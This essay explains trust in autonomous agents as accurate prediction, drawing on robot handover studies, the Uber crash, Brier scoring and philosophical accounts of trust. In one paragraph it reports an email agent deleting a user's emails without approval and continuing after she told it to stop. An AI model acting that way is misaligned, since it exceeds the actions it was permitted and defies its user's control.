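# Calibrated trust in AI agents: trust as accurate prediction, and how it differs from blind faith

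## What there is to predict about an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a machine that senses its surroundings, forecasts what will happen and acts without step-by-step instruction. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and programs that sort email. People who work with these machines have to decide how far to depend on them, usually without knowing much about how they work. Researchers have studied that decision as trust since the 1970s, at first for autopilots and industrial control systems.

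People use the word "trust" loosely. A worker who says she trusts a robot may mean that it rarely breaks down, that she feels at ease beside it, or that she uses it every day. One way to make the word more precise is to treat trust as a prediction. On this view, trusting an agent well means correctly expecting what it will perceive, predict and do. A person can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

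### Three ways to be wrong about one robot

A workshop robot that hands parts to a worker at a bench repeats a cycle of perceiving, predicting and acting. Its camera and software locate the bench, the parts and the worker's hands. The software then estimates, from her posture and last few movements, where she will be in the coming seconds and whether she wants a part. Finally, the arm reaches out, holds still or lets go. The worker has her own picture of this cycle, though she may never have put it into words, and she uses it to time her movements.

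Suppose she reaches in from the side for a dropped screw while the arm is coming down. She thinks the robot sees her hand, but her hand is outside the camera's field of view. People easily assume that a robot sees as much as they do, though human sight spans more than 180 degrees and a typical robot camera covers fewer than 60. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, had 41 people assemble a model aeroplane with the help of Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera covers 54.4 degrees. The participants had to guess whether Pepper could see the tool or part they needed, and then either ask for it or fetch it themselves. They guessed right 66 per cent of the time. Given the layout of the objects, someone who assumed that Pepper saw the whole table would have been right nearly as often, about five times in eight. Yet the participants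 rated their confidence at 5.7 on a seven-point scale. When virtual blocks on the table marked the edges of the robot's view, accuracy rose to 95 per cent and confidence hardly changed. The participants were few, young and from one university, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but people who were often wrong felt about as sure as people who were nearly always right. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the same assumption and how it is likely to lead people to give the robot more responsibility than it can handle.

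Now suppose the worker is in full view of the camera. She finishes a joint and steps back to look at it, which puts her in the lane the robot uses to bring the next part. She thinks the robot predicted this step. But its software predicted that she would stay at the bench, so the robot is already on its way.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, built something close to this workshop. Their robot, a wheeled base with a single arm, carried materials to people who were gluing and painting a wooden birdhouse. Software read each person's posture from a camera and decided when to approach, reach out and withdraw. On recordings of earlier sessions, in which a hidden human had steered the robot, its timing decisions matched the human's more than 98 per cent of the time. In live use, an observer rated 37 per cent of the handovers bad. Anyone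 who knew only the first figure would have expected fewer bad handovers. The most common fault during assembly and painting was a mistimed prediction, in which the robot mistook a gluing or painting gesture for a request and moved in too early. Part of the gap between the two figures may arise because a handover lasted about a minute and a half, which gives software that misjudges one moment in fifty many chances to err.

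The last mistake concerns action. She raises her palm, expecting the arm to stop. The camera detects her hand and the forecast is correct, but nothing in the control program halts the arm at that point in its motion, so it keeps moving. The birdhouse robot had a flaw of this kind. Once its software classified a handover as complete, the robot folded its arm in a fixed motion and stopped monitoring the person, so a participant who wanted to give something back at that moment could not make it wait. The observer noted such errors with 11 of the 20 participants in the first stage of the session alone.

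It is easy to make the same mistake with software agents. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The same set-up had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without her approval and continued after she told it to stop. She had to run to her computer to halt it.

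All three stages can go wrong within a few seconds. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle". With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system was designed to then hold back braking for a full second, as a precaution against false alarms. After that it allowed only a gradual slowdown, because the hardest braking it permitted could no longer prevent the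 collision. Uber's engineers had left such emergencies to the human operator in the driving seat, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

An operator who expected the car to detect pedestrians would have been correct, but that knowledge would not have helped her. She needed to know that the car could detect a person and still misjudge where that person was going, and that it would not brake hard at the last moment if braking would only make a crash less severe. Uber later changed both features, but the case still clearly shows that a correct expectation about one stage implies little about the others.

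### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because she would have no need to trust an agent that could not fail or whose failures could not harm her.

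Earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, a feeling, a willingness to act and an act. Lee and See distinguish these using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the workshop, the worker believes that the robot has not dropped a part all month. Partly because of this, she forms the attitude that it will serve her well. She then decides to let it pass her the sharp chisels too, and holds out her hand without looking up. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assumption that the agent will do its part.

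Whether a worker uses a robot depends on more than her trust in it. She may trust it to fetch a chisel but get the chisel herself because the robot takes too long to start up. She may also distrust it and use it anyway because her deadline is an hour away. Inferring her trust from whether she uses the robot would give the wrong answer in both cases.

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely how well it actually performs, and for what reasons, in the conditions at hand. A robot may be trustworthy with screws but not with panes of glass, or trustworthy only in good light. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish this actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, the impression people form from whatever cues they have. People can underrate a sound system or overrate a poor one.

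People's stated trust in an AI system is also only loosely linked to whether they use it or follow its advice. Everett and colleagues review studies in which people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it, perhaps because the stakes worry them. One cross-cultural study provides some evidence of the reverse. People said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Questionnaires and usage logs therefore measure different things, and heavy use of a product is weak evidence that its users trust it.

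A person overtrusts an agent when her trust exceeds what it can deliver, and undertrusts it (Lee and See say "distrust") when her trust falls short. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had already defined the matching behaviours, misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust disuse, but not always, for the same reasons that trust differs from reliance. Misuse here doesn't imply malice, as it usually does in debates about AI. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse they point to paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of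 disuse. The cure is not obvious, because the braking delay in the Uber car was an attempt to avoid false alarms.

### Telling calibrated trust from blind reliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. The idea goes back to the engineering psychologist Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to set trust at the level the machine deserves and then use the machine accordingly. A person can be right about an agent on average and still be wrong about a particular job. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) gives the example of an agent that scored 99 per cent in testing. Its user cannot tell from the score whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

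From outside, calibrated trust can look exactly like blind reliance. Suppose two workers hold out their hands without looking up, and a reliable robot gives each of them a part. We can tell them apart only by asking what each would do if the odds of success changed. If the workshop fits a worn gripper that drops one part in five, one worker starts to watch the arm or puts a tray under it. The other keeps holding out her hand as before, so her reliance was blind even when the robot worked well and relying on it did her no harm.

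Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give this test a causal form. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's real capability would change the trust. They imagine a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a generous budget pays for both, but making the model worse would not change the interface or the user's trust. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. They propose measuring people's trust, handicapping the system or replacing it with a perfect one, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

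The worker cannot respond to a change she has seen no sign of, so the test should consider what she would do once she could notice the dropped parts. The change also has to be large enough to matter. If a dropped screw delays her by only two seconds, it makes sense to hold out her hand whether one screw in fifty is dropped or one in a thousand. Passing the test does not prove calibration either, because a person can adjust to every change and still expect too much throughout.

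The same question applies to what the agent displays. A green lamp on the robot's arm that shines whenever the power is on will look the same when the gripper is worn. This is theatrical certainty, confidence displayed for effect that does not track the chance of being right. A lamp that turned amber whenever the camera lost sight of the worker's hand would pass the test. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

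Few researchers defend blind reliance, and Everett and colleagues caution their own field against assuming that more trust is better. They disagree about what trust is and whether it is the right thing to calibrate. Some treat trust as a forecast, which is good to the extent that it matches what the agent will perceive, predict and do. Others hold that trust is a moral relationship that requires good will or commitment from the trusted party, so people can only rely on a machine, not trust it. A third view is that trust begins with a leap of faith where the evidence runs out. Still others would calibrate reliance instead of trust, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on what people do with an agent.

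## Trust as an accurate expectation

The best-known statement of the view that trust is a forecast comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 described trust as a subjective probability, or one person's own estimate of how likely another is to act in a certain way. To trust someone is to think it likely enough that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with him. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote this passage in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* to argue against it. In another sentence, Gambetta adds that the person makes this estimate before she can monitor the action, and that she may never be able to monitor it. Papers on computer systems keep repeating that sentence, according to a contributor to MeatballWiki, a website about online communities.

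Psychologists had already defined trust in similar terms, and Lee and See collect some of their definitions. In 1967 Rotter defined trust as the expectancy that one can rely on another's word, and in 1985 Rempel and colleagues tied it to the probability a person assigns to future events. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished the expectation that people will perform their roles competently from the expectation that they will recognise a moral duty to put someone else's interests before their own. A forecast of performance does not cover the expectation of moral duty.

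Economists made the idea more precise. Furlong describes how they came to use "trust" for a theory in which people assign a probability to any future event that matters to a decision, based on everything relevant that they believe. But a worker who has never seen the robot handle glass may have no probability in mind, and Furlong considers the possibility that some calculations are too hard for people even when they have the information.

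Still, the view has much in its favour, mainly because a forecast can be wrong. A worker can check her expectation of a robot against the next hundred parts it handles, but if trust were only a warm feeling, nobody could show her that she had too much of it. The view also explains why more trust is not always better, because a forecast of 95 per cent is worse than one of 60 per cent if the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time. And we can apply the same account of trust to people and machines without first settling what goes on inside a machine. The worker can correctly expect the robot's arm to stop for her hand whether or not anything in the robot resembles concern for her.

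Promise theory is a formal account of cooperation in which each agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) equates trust with one agent's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how reliably another will keep a promise. An agent can make this estimate only if it knows or can infer that there was a promise. A worker who has no idea what a robot arm is meant to do when she raises her palm has nothing to estimate. The estimate is subjective because computing it requires ad hoc choices, such as how much an old failure should still count. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) keeps the core of this idea. An agent condenses its past dealings with another into a single quantity, which it uses to decide whether to depend on the other at all. It decides separately how closely to monitor the work, since checking takes effort.

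### From people to robots

Gambetta was writing about people, but Muir had written about calibrated trust in computerised decision aids a year earlier. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises Muir's advice that designers should make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give users explicit criteria for judging it, and help them decide which functions to hand over. Designers should then find where users' trust is still poorly calibrated and correct it. Muir also wanted them to specify the expectation, meaning what the user is trusting the machine to do. Little of this advice is about increasing trust, and designers who follow it may well end up with users who trust the machine less.

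Lee and See built on this work in 2004. They describe trust as an attitude shaped by feelings as well as calculation, so it is not simply a probability. But they judge whether someone's trust is appropriate by comparing it with what the agent can do, which makes sense only if trust includes an expectation.

In 2020 the roboticists Kok and Soh adapted the idea to robots. They define trust as a latent variable with several dimensions that links past events to a person's later choice to rely on the robot in an uncertain setting. Researchers cannot observe a latent variable directly, so they infer it from what they can observe. In the workshop, they can observe the parts the robot has already handed over and whether the worker now looks up when she holds out her hand, and her trust is whatever connects the two. Kok and Soh chose this definition because engineers can build it into statistical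 models and write algorithms that estimate a person's trust from what she does.

Their definition does not require trust to be accurate. Trust based on a polished interface also meets it, because that trust still connects past events to later reliance. Calibration is an additional requirement, and most later researchers have adopted Lee and See's breakdown of it.

### Right about how much, when and for what

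On a graph with an agent's capability along the bottom and a person's trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a worker expects each of her robots to succeed about 75 per cent of the time, when some succeed half the time and others nearly always. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 experiments and found that people generally rate reliable systems above unreliable ones. In some of the experiments, though, participants showed this failing, trusting the unreliable systems too much and the reliable ones too little.

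Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A worker whose trust has high functional specificity has separate expectations for separate functions, so she may count on the robot to find a chisel but not to hand it over handle first. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it follows changes in the robot's capability from moment to moment, for example when the sun goes behind a cloud. If both are low, she has one opinion of the whole robot, formed over months.

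*Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2023) proposes asking whether A trusts B to do X in context C, instead of just whether A trusts B to do X. Kearns had lent a car to a friend who had just got an American driving licence in a quiet suburb. The friend took it into San Francisco and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the neighbourhood but goes with him in the city, so "Do you trust your friend to drive your car?" has no good answer. If trust is a forecast, Kearns needs one probability that the friend will drive safely in the suburb and another for the city. This holds even if, as one might object, driving in the suburb and driving in the city are different actions rather than the same action in two contexts.

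People find it hard to keep their trust specific to one system or component. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one study in which a subsystem's failure lowered people's trust in the whole system, and another in which one inaccurate system led people to double-check similar systems that worked independently of it. This response is sometimes reasonable. If the same company made all the robots in a workshop, a fault in one is some evidence about the others. Generalizing is a mistake when the faults are unrelated, but a worker usually can't find out whether they are.

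Trust can also become inaccurate when a system's reliability changes, by falling too far or recovering too little. In one experiment in the same survey, people gave a lower rating to a system whose reliability had dropped from perfect to 80 per cent than to one that had been at 80 per cent throughout. When reliability rose instead, their ratings lagged behind the improvement.

### How likely is likely enough

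Gambetta's definition requires the probability to be "high enough", and a little algebra gives a figure. Let *p* be the probability that the robot delivers the part. If it does, the worker saves *B* minutes compared with fetching the part herself. If it fails, she loses *L* minutes compared with fetching it herself. Her average gain from relying on the robot is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and her gain from fetching the part is zero, since that is the baseline. She should therefore rely on the robot when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

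*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

The formula applies when she cares only about her average time and can't quickly check on the robot midway. If a failure loses 99 times as much time as a success saves, she should rely on the robot only when she expects it to succeed more than 99 times in 100.

Suppose the workshop robot succeeds 98 per cent of the time in bright light and 60 per cent in dim light, and handles half the parts in each. A success saves the worker 1 minute. A failure loses her 3 minutes, because she has to wait for the arm, pick the part off the floor and then do the job herself. The threshold is 3 / (1 + 3), or 75 per cent.

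One worker has noticed that the robot succeeds 79 per cent of the time overall, so she expects 79 per cent whatever the light, which is correct on average. Since this is above the break-even rate of 75 per cent, she always relies on the robot. In bright light she gains 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.92 minutes a part. In dim light she loses 0.60 minutes a part, because 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60. Over the two conditions she gains an average of 0.16 minutes a part.

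Her colleague expects a success rate of 98 per cent in bright light and 60 per cent in dim light, so she relies on the robot only in bright light. This saves her 0.92 minutes a part on half the parts and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.46 minutes. Both workers trust the robot equally on average, but the colleague saves 0.30 minutes (18 seconds) more per part, which adds up to an hour over 200 parts.

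How useful the colleague's extra knowledge is depends on how much time a failure loses. If a failure lost only 1 minute, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent, and both workers would rely on the robot in any light and save 0.58 minutes a part. If a failure lost 4 minutes, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. The worker who expects 79 per cent would then stop using the robot altogether, even in bright light, where it would still save her 0.90 minutes a part. With the same belief about the robot, she misuses it in the dark when a failure loses 3 minutes and neglects it in the light when a failure loses 4. Knowing about the light helps only when the threshold lies between 60 and 98 per cent, which here means that a failure loses between 1.5 and 49 minutes.

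### Scoring the forecasts

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade probability forecasts that works equally well for the two workers. The score is the average, over many cases, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Nobody can expect to improve their score by exaggerating their confidence or otherwise stating a probability they don't believe.

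The worker who always expects 79 per cent scores 0.21² = 0.0441 when the robot succeeds and 0.79² = 0.6241 when it fails. Successes make up 79 per cent of the cases, so her average is 0.1659. Her colleague averages 0.0196 in bright light and 0.24 in dim light, which gives 0.1298 overall.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

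To compute them, we first group the cases by the person's forecast. The calibration error is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual success rate in each group, averaged over all cases. (Murphy called this "reliability", which could be confused here with the robot's reliability.) Resolution is the squared difference between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by the overall failure rate, here 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659. It depends on the robot, so the worker's forecasts don't affect it.

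Both workers have a calibration error of zero. The one who always expects 79 per cent puts every case into a single group, so her resolution is also zero and her score equals the uncertainty. Her colleague has two groups, each 19 percentage points from the overall rate, which gives a resolution of 0.19² = 0.0361. This is the difference between their scores.

Murphy's resolution differs slightly from Lee and See's. The last two rows of this table add workers who illustrate the difference.

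| Expects in bright / dim light | Relies on the robot | Minutes gained per part | Calibration error | Murphy's resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% / 79% | always | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.1659 |
| 98% / 60% | in bright light | 0.46 | 0 | 0.0361 | 0.1298 |
| 80% / 78% | always | 0.16 | 0.0324 | 0.0361 | 0.1622 |
| 60% / 98% | in dim light | −0.30 | 0.1444 | 0.0361 | 0.2742 |

The worker who expects 80 and 78 per cent barely adjusts her expectations to the light. Her resolution is poor by Lee and See's definition, since a 38-point difference in capability moves her trust by only 2 points. By Murphy's measure, her resolution is as good as anyone's, because she sorts the parts into two groups with very different success rates, and the numbers she attaches to the groups don't affect her score. Even the worker who has the two conditions backwards gets the highest possible score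 for resolution, and her mistake is counted as calibration error.

The table also shows that a better Brier score doesn't always save time. The worker who expects 80 and 78 per cent scores slightly better than the one who always expects 79, but both of her forecasts are above the 75 per cent threshold, so she does the same thing and saves the same amount of time. For a single job, improving a forecast saves time only if it moves the forecast across the threshold.

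### What the expectation rests on

A worker could learn about the light by counting dropped parts. She could also learn how the camera works and conclude, before ever seeing the robot fail, that it will struggle on dull afternoons. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its current use matches what they intended. A worker who knows that the designers meant the robot to carry wood and screws has reason to be careful about having it carry a hot soldering iron, however good its record with screws.

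A record by itself can mislead. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) recounts an early warning by Knee and Schryver, who studied the role of human operators in automated systems. They thought miscalibrated trust came partly from machines that performed consistently well at tasks their operators did not fully understand, because such success could encourage blind reliance. The worker who knows only that the robot succeeds 79 per cent of the time may face a similar risk, even though her figure is correct.

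People also use one kind of information about a machine to infer another. They watch what it does and guess how it works, or learn what it is for and guess how well it will perform. Lee and See report that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis and steadier when it has several. According to the psychologists they review, trust in close relationships rests mainly on predictability at first, then on dependability, and finally on faith. Steady trust can still be inaccurate, as the case of the worn gripper shows.

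Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against the view that trust is just a forecast. They respond to the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that if trust is just a probability, the word adds nothing and economists should drop it. They accept this conditional but deny its premise. They imagine a father who is anxious because a young man from his son's school will be accompanying his daughter. He asks his son about the young man's upbringing, character and morals, not for the probability that the young man will attack her. A bare probability cannot explain why these facts matter to him and the colour of the young man's car doesn't.

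They also point out that the reasons behind a probability affect what a person does about it. Suppose two workers both expect the robot to succeed only 60 per cent of the time, one because its camera cannot pick out the parts and the other because its software gives priority to another bench. A lamp will help with the first problem but not the second, so the workers will act differently.

Defenders of the forecast view should accept this good objection to treating trust as one number. But most of what Castelfranchi and Falcone want to add is also prediction. The worker who understands the camera expects the success rate to rise if someone switches on a lamp, and she can test this. The father asks about character because he thinks it helps predict what the young man will do. An accurate expectation is then a set of forecasts for different functions and circumstances, including circumstances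 that have not yet come up. It doesn't cover Barber's second expectation, that the other person has a duty towards us. A father who finds out that he was wrong about the young man will also feel that the young man has let him down.

### Measuring the gap

If calibrated trust is a match between the reliability a person expects from a system and its actual reliability, researchers ought to measure both and compare them. Wischnewski and colleagues found that experimenters most commonly gave some participants a reliable system and others an unreliable one, then checked whether the first group reported more trust. This is a weaker test, because participants could pass it while overtrusting both systems. For example, they could expect 99 per cent success from a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 90 per cent from one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

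Other researchers measure the correlation between trust and reliability. This is closer to the definition, but a person who overestimates every machine's reliability by exactly ten points will still show a perfect correlation. Correlation can also miss overreaction, where people's trust changes in the right direction but by much too much.

A third method compares what people do with what would have been best. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or leave to an automated aid. The experimenters used the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy to work out how many images a participant ought to delegate, in effect applying a reliance threshold. Only 18 of the 96 papers measured behaviour in this way. This method has the opposite weakness, since someone may delegate too many images out of tiredness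 rather than trust. Mehrotra and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's judgements of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies among the 96 papers. Only a few researchers recruited experts, even for specialist tasks such as screening baggage, and participants seldom had much to lose. Many questionnaires have separate questions about performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analysed the answers separately, which makes it hard to tell what people were mistaken about.

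Questionnaires alone also cannot show whether trust is calibrated. Beltrão and colleagues worked with a scale that measures people's propensity to trust a technology, and they acknowledge that scores from different studies are hard to compare. To make the scores easier to interpret, they surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments. They propose that moderate to high trust is generally about right, and that people who say they trust a system completely may be overtrusting it. Their proposal is a reasonable prompt to look more closely, but it cannot establish whether trust is calibrated because the surveys did not test how well the systems work.

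Some evidence also suggests that trusting people are not the most easily fooled. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. The result comes from one condition of one experiment, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if a trusting disposition led to overtrust.

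*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that repeatedly estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during use, then subtracts the second from the first. If the difference is above a set threshold, the program classifies the user as overtrusting. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the program classifies the user as undertrusting. In either case, it shows a warning or changes the instructions to the underlying language model. Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps, while a hidden researcher inserted flaws into some of the answers.

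The program estimates trustworthiness with a method for combining conflicting evidence. Each piece of evidence divides one unit of belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". The estimate is the combined share for "trustworthy" plus half the undecided share. At the start these shares were 0.85 and 0.15, so the estimate was 0.925. The program estimates the user's trust from her ratings and from whether she accepts each answer. Acceptance carries about 85 per cent of the weight, so this second estimate mostly measures reliance.

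In one of the law sessions, the participant began with an estimated trust of 0.658, and the program immediately classified her as undertrusting. By the fifth step her trust had risen to 0.876, while two inserted flaws had lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492, so the program classified her as heavily overtrusting. One step later her trust fell to 0.650. The researcher recorded each flaw before the participant could see the flawed answer, so she counted as overtrusting at the fifth step only because she had not yet read it.

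Ding and colleagues openly report what went wrong. The starting value of 0.925 was the language model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, which has little to do with how well the model handles a particular legal dispute. As a result, all 15 participants counted as undertrusting before they had typed anything. The researchers had also set the lowest threshold for law, where they thought the stakes were highest, so that the program would intervene most readily there. But it intervened least often in law, on 64 per cent of steps compared with 82 per cent in finance, because the gaps in the law sessions happened to be smaller.

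When participants trusted the chatbot too much, correcting its answer narrowed the gap between their trust and its score in all six cases, while adding an explanation did so in only one of four. However, the researchers counted every correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which automatically raised its score, so the gap could close without any change in what the participant expected. In 16 of the 25 instances in which a flaw lowered the chatbot's score, the estimate of the participant's trust did not change.

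CRiDiT's underlying problem is that it compares one estimate with another. A hidden researcher judged how serious each flaw was, using unvalidated weights, so a large gap may mean that either the user or the researcher is wrong about the chatbot. A Brier score avoids this by comparing each expectation with what happened. Ding and colleagues want to move in that direction, with tasks in which people choose between options whose quality is independently known, so that a bad choice can clearly be attributed to the person who made it. The outcome is easy to check in the workshop, where everyone can see whether the part has arrived, but for a legal analysis someone first has to establish what a good answer would have been.

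## Trust as a moral relationship

A person can predict someone perfectly without trusting them. Suppose an army is besieging a town, and its gunners stop firing at noon every day to eat. The townspeople stake their lives on this pattern by fetching water at noon, and they are right every time, but they would hardly say that they trust the gunners. If the gunners ate late one day and kept firing, the townspeople's prediction would be wrong, but the gunners would not have betrayed them. Now suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire at noon. The townspeople may be no surer than before that the firing will stop, but gunners who fired at noon would now be breaking their word.

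Before the agreement, the townspeople had a predictive expectation that the gunners would hold their fire. The agreement also gave them a normative expectation that the gunners owed it to them not to fire. If the gunners fire anyway, the townspeople's prediction was wrong and they should revise it. But they were right about what the gunners owed them, and the gunners are at fault. Many philosophers hold that trust requires a normative expectation like this, so in their view someone who only predicts, however accurately, does not yet trust.

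### Good will, betrayal and commitment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier drew the distinction between trust and reliance that most later writers start from. In her account, we trust people when we depend on their good will towards us. We merely rely on them when we count on their habits, their fear or some other motive unrelated to caring about us. Immanuel Kant, for example, kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on his habits.

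Someone can both trust and rely on the same person. In another of Baier's examples, a poisoner has tampered with the food in a local shop. Customers who keep buying there may rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he cares about his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cost him money. Baier also thinks trust should take account of evidence. Reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. Very little good will may be enough, as she thinks we trust even enemies not to shoot when we put out a white flag.

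Baier also treats trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which we leave something we care about with another person and give her some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she means well. So good will does not guarantee trustworthiness even on Baier's account. The parents also need the babysitter to understand the limits of the job, much as Summer Yue needed her email agent to understand that it could only suggest deletions.

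Richard Holton argued in 1994 that trusting someone differs from merely relying on them because the person who trusts is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails her and grateful if he doesn't. He imagines a climber who can take either a rope or her companion's hand and thinks them equally reliable. She has a reason to take the hand that she doesn't have for the rope, because trusting her companion moves their relationship forward a little. If Holton is right, a person who expects two options to be equally reliable can still have different reasons for choosing each.

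Betrayal also differs from a bad outcome. The philosopher Kelsall imagines that Sally tells Joanne a dark secret. Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can spread it. Joanne has betrayed Sally even though the secret goes no further. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, argues that someone can also fail to do what she promised and still be true to the promise, if circumstances have changed so much that doing it would harm the person she promised. Someone who judged only by outcomes would therefore rate Joanne above the friend who stayed true to her promise.

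Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that the other person's commitment, not their motives, separates trust from reliance. One of her examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, concerns a worker who reliably brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities. A colleague may count on the leftovers, but the worker has never committed to feeding her, so she relies on him without trusting him.

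Hawley's later book, as quoted by Kelsall, defines trust as believing that someone has committed herself to doing something and relying on her to do it. Distrust is the same belief without the reliance. A commitment can be implicit. For example, someone who answers a question about whether there is beer in the fridge takes on a commitment to answer honestly. Hawley's definitions imply that neither trust nor distrust applies where there is no commitment, so someone who won't put books on a wobbly shelf does not, in her sense, distrust the shelf. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a critique of Hawley's account, notes that philosophers had paid far less attention to distrust than to trust.

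The accounts can disagree about the same case. Kelsall describes Sarah, who needs a cat-sitter, and her mortal enemy Anna, who loves cats so much that she would look after Sarah's as well as any friend. On Baier's account, Sarah can rely on Anna but not trust her, because Anna bears her no good will. On Hawley's account, Sarah can trust Anna if Anna agrees to do the job, because agreeing commits her to it. Whether anyone can trust a machine may therefore depend on what trust requires beyond reliance.

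### The argument that nobody can trust AI

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which apply the term to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that applying it to the technology is a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. To trust someone to do something, a person must be confident that they will do it, believe that they are competent, and be vulnerable if they fail. People can be in this position towards an AI system.
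2. The rational account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction, requires nothing more. AI therefore meets it.
3. But the rational account describes only reliance, because it ignores the other party's motives and leaves no room for betrayal.
4. The affective account, which is Baier's, requires the other party to act out of good will and to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. AI systems feel nothing, so nothing can move them.
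5. The normative account requires the other party to understand what they ought to do and to be a proper target of blame if they don't do it. AI systems are not responsible for their actions.
6. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Hardly anyone disputes that people can be confident in a machine and vulnerable to it. The claim that prediction amounts only to reliance is more doubtful. Ryan supports it with a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know this, so he could disappoint them but not betray them. Yet on the rational account, his good record means they can trust him. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill, who observed that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may differ over whether to trust him. For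 example, people sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before.

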